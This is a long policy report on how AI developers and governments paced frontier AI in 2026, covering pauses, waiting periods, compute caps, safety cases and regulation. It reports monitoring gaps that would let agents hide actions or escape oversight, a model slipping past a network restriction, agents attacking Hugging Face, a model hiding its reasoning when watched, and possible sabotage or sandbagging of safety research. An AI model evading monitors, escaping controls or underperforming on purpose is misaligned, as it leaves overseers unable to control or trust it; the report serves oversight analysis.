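Outsiders had examined some of OpenAI's safeguards before either large restart, but not the decisions to restart. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to study the system that monitors its AI agents. This study was separate from their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They published a summary on 22 October.

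CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports several weaknesses:

- An agent could have hidden hundreds of its recent actions from the monitors.
- A Codex agent could in principle have got around its safety restrictions and done anything that the employee running it had permission to do.
- Two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents.
- Only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring at all.

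Incomplete coverage weakens even a very good monitor. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a safety case, that a monitor catches 97% of the sabotage in the traffic it checks. If it checks 94% of the traffic, and sabotage is equally common throughout, it catches about 91% of all sabotage. If it checks 75%, it catches about 73%. A misaligned agent that knew which traffic went unchecked could evade the monitor much more often than these averages suggest.

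The reviewers were looking for ways agents could evade the monitors, not for evidence that agents had done so. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so some of the gaps may have closed before the August restart. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood have not verified those repairs.

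The review's terms were restrictive. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had a better arrangement at Anthropic, where it could publicly challenge redactions. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why a reviewer should be unable to confirm that a company has fixed a known flaw.

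OpenAI had useful outside criticism by the time it restarted in October, but only OpenAI itself confirmed that it was ready. Its agreements of 16 November came closer to providing outside confirmation, since one has METR look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run. If a reviewer had repeated the escape tests after the repairs, outsiders would have had better grounds for confidence than either the August review or OpenAI's own statement gave them.

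### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to the release of its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group got access to it on the day of the announcement, so holding it back reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not keep it entirely inside the company.

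Anthropic also halted some testing and training over the summer after discovering that its models had hacked real websites during tests. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

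Stopping before pretraining, rather than later, gives a company time to secure its machines before it has model weights worth stealing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is building new computing systems for this purpose and moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment work. Changing the training data or methods is also easier before the company has spent months on a run.

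Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He also described the delays in launching models internally and commercially as costly. But Anthropic can still make progress during six weeks without pretraining, because it can keep improving its existing models and using them to help its researchers.

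Investors did not appear to be put off by the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, more than double their rise at the opening. But the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

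### Holding releases and waiting 14 days

Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the hold will last until the company is better at flagging misuse. The hold addresses the risk that customers will use a model for hacking or weapons, but it does little about a model that does not serve its developer, because Anthropic can still use the model internally.

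The waiting period addresses the problem more directly. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study the new model before it helps build its successor. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it is consistent for him to ask for a longer wait than Anthropic adopts alone.

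The rule exempts safety, security and alignment work. Some exemption is unavoidable, because people can't study a model without running it. But studying a new model is very different from letting it do safety research. A misaligned model would have good reason to interfere with the tests and monitoring tools that might expose it or its successor, which is how Agent-4 does its damage in *AI 2027*. If the exemption covers research done by the new model, the rule keeps the model off capability work for its first two weeks but allows it to do work where misalignment could be at least as harmful. A better rule would let researchers test the new model immediately but have them use an older, better-understood model as their assistant.

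### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause in pretraining happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, won't see when training starts, and have no say in whether the security and alignment work is finished. To them, a run delayed because machines arrived late would look the same as one delayed for safety.

In documents filed for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told prospective investors on 26 October that it had decided to put off pretraining its next base model by over a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. Tech Trenches, which quotes these passages, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties.

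The filing also came before November, when pretraining was originally due to start, so Anthropic did not miss its date and then invent a safety reason for the benefit of Amodei's essay. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A delay can be both a business risk and a sign of leadership, although critics see a company presenting the same fact to investors as one and to the public as the other. Accepting possible losses makes a safety measure more impressive.

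The quoted passages from the filing don't give the original start date or show that Anthropic would have been ready to start then. They mention only the theft of weights, so Amodei's word is the only evidence that Anthropic is using the time to improve alignment. An embedded evaluator could settle much of this with little effort by comparing the old and new schedules, checking what the delayed run needed, and publishing a short confirmation.

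The 14-day rule is harder to check, because compliance depends on how Anthropic classifies thousands of separate jobs. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety work. Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator who could judge the boundary, but contains no commitment to have anyone verify the wait or to publish a record of how staff used the model. The blogger compares the rule to written instructions for coding agents, citing one agent that did not follow an instruction in capital letters, and prefers limits that software enforces. Such limits would suit this rule well, because Anthropic could withhold a new model from its capability teams for two weeks and let an evaluator inspect the access records.

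Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings have tended to come close to product launches or fundraising. The evidence for this is thin, because Anthropic launched models so often that almost any essay would have appeared near a launch. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 six days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The blogger admits to having no proof that anyone timed the warnings. The pauses were limited in scope, since Anthropic kept selling new models through the autumn while it postponed work on a later one.

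OpenAI's restart raises the same difficulty, because nobody outside the company could have told from public information that training had resumed on 1 October. Outsiders mostly learn about pauses and restarts when a company chooses to tell them, so they can't measure how often companies pause. They may also never hear of an early restart or a warning that led to no pause.

### Google and Meta meanwhile

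Google kept releasing models through the autumn. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, when Google launched Gemini 4 Neon. Google says that Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow down. Google may have delayed some work internally without this showing in its releases, but those releases would have given little reassurance to a competitor that had put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

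ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. His position is coherent if the danger comes from faults in individual models, which each company can find and fix before release. But a company can delay a release without slowing the rate at which AI systems build their successors, so his position is much less convincing if the danger comes from that speed.

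### Would catching an escape persuade developers to stop?

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. He imagined a company whose AI systems do almost all of its intellectual work, and which catches one of them trying to hack its way out of the datacentre. Some employees want to shut the systems down. Others reply that one incident could have several explanations, that the systems are enormously valuable, and that competitors are close behind.

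OpenAI's behaviour in September is some evidence against a simple version of this prediction, that commercial pressure will always prevent a pause. After a model got past a network restriction, OpenAI stopped training and using its most capable models with tools, even though its rivals were releasing new models. It also gave up further training of the model responsible.

OpenAI's response was closer to what Shlegeris feared. It treated the escape mainly as a security flaw. It fixed the flaw, looked for others, cut off internet access and restarted after 11 days. These were sensible measures that would help whatever the model's aims were, but a company can take them all without learning why the model looked for a way out or whether its other models would do the same. The earlier attack on Hugging Face had also led to a pause and a restart, and METR thought that a full investigation of that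 incident alone might take weeks or months.

The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI had a weaker warning and could stop more easily. The model in September reached a chatbot, and there is no public evidence that it was trying to copy itself, hide from its developers or pursue a lasting aim of its own, as in Shlegeris's example. The weaker warning might have made OpenAI less willing to stop, but pausing was also much less disruptive. People still set the company's research priorities and could spend 11 days on security, with older models to help them. Shlegeris's doubts concern a company that would lose nearly all its researchers by switching off its models, and would have to decide whether to do so while people could still dispute the remaining evidence.

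## Carrying on, slowing down or stopping: what each option buys

Some people thought the pauses and delays of 2026 were unnecessary, while others thought they were far too short to matter. The two groups disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe and whether anyone would use the extra time well.

### The case for carrying on

Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies can delay individual models, as Meta did with Muse, without the whole industry slowing down. People would then get the benefits of each model as soon as it was ready.

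The main reason to carry on is the benefits that smarter AI could bring. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, point to faster scientific discovery, help in finding treatments for diseases and better defences against cyberattacks. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also want limits on how capable AI becomes, and see no conflict between those limits and continued development.

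Supporters of carrying on can also question the reasons for slowing down. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter last summer asking the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who doubts any of these claims has little reason to accept a delay in new medicines.

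Another argument for continuing is that safety researchers need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense for this reason. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he compares studying them for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from. But next year's models will presumably be more informative still, so the same argument could be made against a pause at any time.

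President Trump rejected a slowdown on simpler grounds, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His argument assumes that the winner controls the AI it has built.

Zuckerberg's approach depends on catching problems before release, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no amount of care over releases would have stopped them. People may also lose less from a slowdown than it seems. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Businesses and scientists have barely begun to take advantage of those models. People would give up only the additional benefit of better ones.

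### The case for pacing

Two developments persuaded Amodei that the industry had to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He fears that within 6–12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

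By "pacing," Amodei means that training continues, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

In his November essay, Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats the probability of misalignment as given, including the worked example's 5%. He rejects stopping because authoritarian states might then build AI first, because the benefits are so large, and because he believes people can build AI safely.

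Altman takes a similar position. In remarks reported in the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that pacing means accepting slower progress than a company could otherwise make, but not stopping. He thought pacing was well worth the slower progress, and said that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies could justify recklessness.

In their essay, Altman and Brockman propose a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains their reasoning that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if they could no longer understand what it was doing. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Altman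 and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

The essay proposes measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity much. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which helps. But Diario TI notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

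The word "pacing" covers a wide range of policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the idea of choosing how fast AI develops but complains that nobody knows what it would involve. This vagueness lets opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and it lets supporters claim benefits that no actual policy would deliver.

### The case for stopping

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

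Lifland and Amodei differ most over how much time safety requires. Amodei speaks of a year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that developers are not close to knowing how to align superintelligence. If Lifland is right, a slowdown by American companies alone would end with most of the work undone. Both estimates are judgements, because nobody has a good way to measure how much alignment research remains.

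Some researchers became more worried after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Zvi's newsletter *AI #194* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo now expects AI to rapidly improve itself in 2027, and that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a material risk of an AI takeover within 6–12 months. Zvi takes these warnings seriously but thinks many people have changed their views too much, and he advises readers to be ready for a fairly normal 2029 as well.

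Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h when he needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the proposed speed to 85 km/h. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do.

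This principle is hard to dispute if stopping delays the disaster. But one company's halt achieves much less if a rival would soon cause the same disaster. Supporters of a policy called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", argue that the halt would also raise awareness, because nobody could ignore the warning if a leading company shut down its own research. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has argued against SURA. Häggström, Zvi and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it against him.

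### Gating each step on a safety case

One way to slow down is to make a company prove that each step is safe before taking it. If outside auditors aren't convinced by the safety case for a new model, the company has to halt until it has dealt with their concerns. It can still do everything short of the blocked step, including selling older models and researching better training methods.

In August, AI Futures Project described a well-run system of gates as the ideal. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A general slowdown would leave that model in use, whereas a gate would force the company to withdraw it. Gates also give companies a reason to choose safer designs, such as models that reason in readable English, even when these are less efficient.

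In the group's illustrative example, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and gates might reduce it to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that would mean allowing each a risk of about 1% a month, which would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months if the companies' risks were independent. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

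By 30 November the same organisation had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which raises two main objections. The first is that a gate stops only the dangerous step, so hackers could still steal the methods for building a dangerous model from a company that never deployed one. The second is that a promise to stop later is hard for others to believe, and when the stop comes it may leave too little time to negotiate with other countries. Companies might also avoid difficult tests, such as those of hacking ability, so as not to produce evidence against themselves.

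Westover's second objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval. A company could get that approval by persuading the auditors, without breaking any rule. The lack of a clear standard would also let a government favour one company over another, or block a safe model for too long.

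The release of Astra gives this some support. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would have blocked the release.

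Amodei takes the other side in an essay published on the same day as Westover's post. He wants governments to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, since companies cannot weigh the public's interests fairly against their own. So the critics accept gates like this one but object to relying on them alone. Their objection is persuasive, because a gate is weakest when the evidence is ambiguous, while a waiting period or a cap on computing power applies whatever the evidence shows.

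### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits which models can do AI research. A company may train, test and sell a new model, but must keep using older ones to improve later models until the period ends. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60–90 days. In August, AI Futures Project suggested nine months. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap.

The wait costs less time than its length suggests, because research goes on with the older model. Suppose that a new model would make research $r$ times as fast as its predecessor does. During a wait of $T$ days, the older model does work that the new one would have finished in $T/r$ days, so the delay is

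$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 75-day wait delays research by 12.5 days and a 14-day wait by just over two. If it doubles the speed of research, the delays are 37.5 days and seven. Häggström calculates that six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would delay development by at most 84 days, assuming for the sake of argument that nothing happens during the waits. If research continued during the waits and each generation doubled the speed of research, the total delay would be 42 days.

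The formula also shows why a waiting period has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to have little effect on them.

Lifland gives estimates from the group's much more detailed forecasting model:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
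|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for 60–90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the company keeps the rule in force throughout AI's rapid self-improvement.

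The same model suggests that putting off a pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, so the later run can presumably start with better methods. Anthropic's 14-day rule got less attention than its six-week delay, but it would slow AI development more if the company kept to it.

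The simplest way to evade a waiting period is to improve a model in steps too small to trigger it. Anthropic's rule covers models that "advance the frontier", and Amodei's proposed law covers those with "significantly greater capabilities", so whether a model is covered depends largely on who interprets these phrases. A company could also describe capability research as safety work, which is exempt. AI Futures Project would prefer to keep exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to evade.

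The wait is also meant to give people time to study the new model. METR thinks a full investigation of the Hugging Face attack could take weeks or months. By that measure, 14 days is enough for a quick look, while 60–90 days might allow a full investigation.

### Caps on computing power for research

Companies use computing power to run experiments, train models and run the AI systems that do research. A cap limits the total computing power they can use for these activities and leaves them free to sell their existing models. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something physical to control.

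In August, the AI Futures Project suggested requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause. Westover would cap research spending at zero, or at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026.

A company might evade the cap by having an outside firm run its models and return the output as training data, or by training on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both and have auditors check. The company might also pass off capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety allocation, so a company that cheated would be paying for research that also benefited its rivals. But companies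 may keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to protect them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the newest models.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on research computing, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on the size of any one training run. A company that hid some of its research computing would still need to hide a very large training run to make full use of it.

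The cap's effect depends on whether it is a fixed amount or a share of the company's computing power. Suppose a company cuts research from half of its computing power to 5%. Research loses 90% of its computing power at first, but if the company's total triples every year, research will have as much as before in about two years.

How much a cap slows progress also depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the *time horizon* of AI models, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight. This follows from the assumption that better algorithms come from running experiments. The paper calls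 the assumption contestable because it rules out a runaway improvement in software alone. If AI researchers learned to make large advances with few experiments, a cap would delay progress much less than it does in the model, and it would fail in the situation that people fear most.

According to AI Futures Project, a cap set at a constant share mostly adds time while models are still relatively weak, whereas a waiting period based on the age of models adds more time later. The group considers later time more valuable because the danger is greater then and more capable models can help with safety. Earlier time is useful for a company with poor security, which can protect itself before it has anything that would be very dangerous if stolen.

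### What developers would do with the time

Westover wants companies to use a slowdown to secure themselves against hackers working for foreign states, to do alignment work that adds little to capabilities, and to develop a science of risk assessment. Amodei wants them to study current models, which he considers an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. He also thinks society needs time to debate how to use AI.

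Improving security takes much less time than developing a science of risk assessment. Security work mostly applies known methods, and OpenAI found and fixed many weaknesses in 11 days. That science does not yet exist, and nobody can promise it by a given date. A pause of a few weeks can therefore improve the security around a model but is unlikely to show what the model's aims are.

It is also unclear when slowing down would help most. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against an outright pause because nobody knows when the critical period will come. Pausing too early would stop progress while safety work achieves relatively little, and would prevent people from learning when the critical period is. The essay argues instead for measures to slow progress that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

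In August, the members of AI Futures Project were confident only that aggressive pacing would be good once AI could fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately would also be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly positive. By December, Lifland was presenting an immediate pause as the group's view.

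### Letting AI models do the safety research

Many plans for a slowdown count on *automated alignment research*, in which AI models do much of the work of making AI safe. Thousands of copies of a model could test ideas around the clock, so a one-year pause might produce many years' worth of research. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" and doubts that they would lead to safe superintelligence within a year or two.

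The models may not be good enough at safety research yet. *AI #194* reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on such tasks. The model may simply lack the ability, since safety research offers fewer clear right answers to train on than programming does. But a misaligned model might also do this work badly on purpose, as Agent-4 does. A company that saw only weak results could not immediately tell which explanation was right.

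Good results would need checking too. Some safety research is easy to verify. For example, people can test a model's proposed way past a monitor by trying it. It is much harder to check whether a new training method produces loyal models, because that requires a reliable test of loyalty, and the developer wanted the research because it lacks one.

Checking a sample of the work helps against some kinds of sabotage. Suppose a model produces 400 research results and falsifies 20 of them, and checkers repeat a random tenth of the experiments. If repeating an experiment always exposes a false result, the checkers have an 88% chance of catching at least one. If the model falsifies only the single result that matters most, the chance falls to 10%. The company can do better by always repeating the results it most relies on, but those are likely to take the longest to repeat.

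An older, better-understood model would be safer as an assistant, but slower and less capable. Timing a pause involves the same tradeoff, since the later it comes, the more helpful the available models are and the harder it is to check their work. A company that pauses because it doubts its best model should plan without counting on that model's help, which makes Lifland's "many years" more plausible.

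### Whether the lost progress comes back in a jump

A common objection to slowing down is that chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, so AI then advances faster than it would have without one. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on the computing power used for training would lead to a jump in progress only if the limit ended suddenly, whether because a government lifted it or because companies evaded it, and if progress could then return most of the way to where it would have been.

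Suppose that AI capability rises by one point a month and that the dangerous range, where people most need time, runs from 20 to 30 points. Suppose also that developers pause for 12 months, and that capability then rises at twice the usual speed until it catches up with its old trend.

| | Enters dangerous range | Leaves it | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 |
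| Pause at month 10, no catching up | Month 32 | Month 42 | 10 |
| Pause at month 10, then catching up | Month 27 | Month 32 | 5 |
| Pause at month 25, then catching up | Month 20 | Month 39.5 | 19.5 |

If progress catches up after a pause, the early pause gives people seven more months to prepare but halves the time they have with dangerous models. That may be a bad trade if the most useful safety work requires those models. The later pause nearly doubles the time with dangerous models, even though progress speeds up just as much afterwards. The objection is therefore strong against pausing early and lifting the pause all at once, but weak against pausing when a company already has a model it cannot trust.

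Some brakes also allow more catching up than others once they end. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay is an extreme case, since the company makes up about 94% of the six weeks. A waiting period leads to little catching up, because ending a 90-day rule would bring into use only the models that companies had finished in the past 90 days. Caps on research computing carry the greatest risk, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and could switch them to research as soon as the cap ended. AI Futures Project calls such a stock of chips "dry tinder" and worries about it most under international agreements, which could last for years. A government can reduce the danger by raising the cap in steps, provided it still controls the cap when companies and voters are impatient for it to end.

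## What governments can decide, and what they have decided

A waiting period or a cap on research computing slows the field most when it applies to every competitor, and a government can impose one on every developer under its jurisdiction. In the earlier example, a law that held back every American company would let a developer pause for about three and a half months without falling behind, instead of about a week.

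But governments know less than the companies do and depend largely on the companies' test results. The White House learned that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk when OpenAI volunteered the information in August. Governments also want AI for their armed forces and economies, and they fear what a rival state would do with it, so a president can be as reluctant to stop development as a company's chief executive.

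### Duties to report and powers to halt

Most laws on frontier AI oblige companies to tell officials things. Few let officials stop anything.

The European Commission has the strongest standing power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a company to reduce a danger or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evidence can come from the company's filings, its own tests or a warning from a panel of independent scientists. To demand measures against a large-scale danger, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern", a much lower standard than proof.

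These powers apply to the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and largely exempts models that a company uses only internally. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe has to assess its risks during development. But the Commission has no clear power to make Anthropic stop using an internal model such as Model 2 to build a successor in California.

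California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which Europe's law mostly does not cover. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies.

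New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. He supported all three but now thinks transparency is not enough.

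| Authority | Release | Training and internal use | Basis for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can restrict or recall a model in the EU | No clear power | Filings, its own tests, expert warnings |
| US Commerce Department | Can bar foreign nationals from a model | Can bar a company's foreign staff | A national security judgement |
| California, New York, Illinois | No direct power to halt | No direct power to halt | Companies' reports |
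| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | Tests that companies agree to |

Governments can also try the courts, as Florida's attorney general has done against OpenAI. China requires companies to register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so its officials can hold back a release. In the United States, where the leading developers are, Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), and no official has a power designed to stop a dangerous training run.

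### The order against Fable 5

The American government has forced two AI models off the market. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

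The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of them against a particular frontier model. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying system, but Fable had safeguards that limited what the public could do with it. The evidence against Fable was a reported jailbreak, or way of getting past those safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says the evidence came from a trusted partner of the government, which CNN learned was Amazon.

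Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak mattered. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports the company as saying that officials had given it only verbal details of one narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company also said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

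The department let some approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. They add that the order raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the White House had approved. OpenAI complied but objected to the practice as a long-term arrangement.

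The government can therefore act within hours, on evidence it doesn't publish. But it was concerned that customers would misuse Fable, not that the model failed to serve Anthropic. This kind of order is also badly suited to a misaligned model, because American staff can keep using the model internally, including to build the next one.

### The White House Accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. Executive Order 14409, issued before the summer's incidents, set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities and a scheme to give trusted partners early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the order as continuing a voluntary approach.

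Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several others attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

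The one-page text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well;
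- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Each company chooses its own evaluator, and none of the four layers includes a condition under which a company has to stop training. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord's main practical value is that it covers training as well as release, and that Meta and xAI have publicly accepted outside evaluation.

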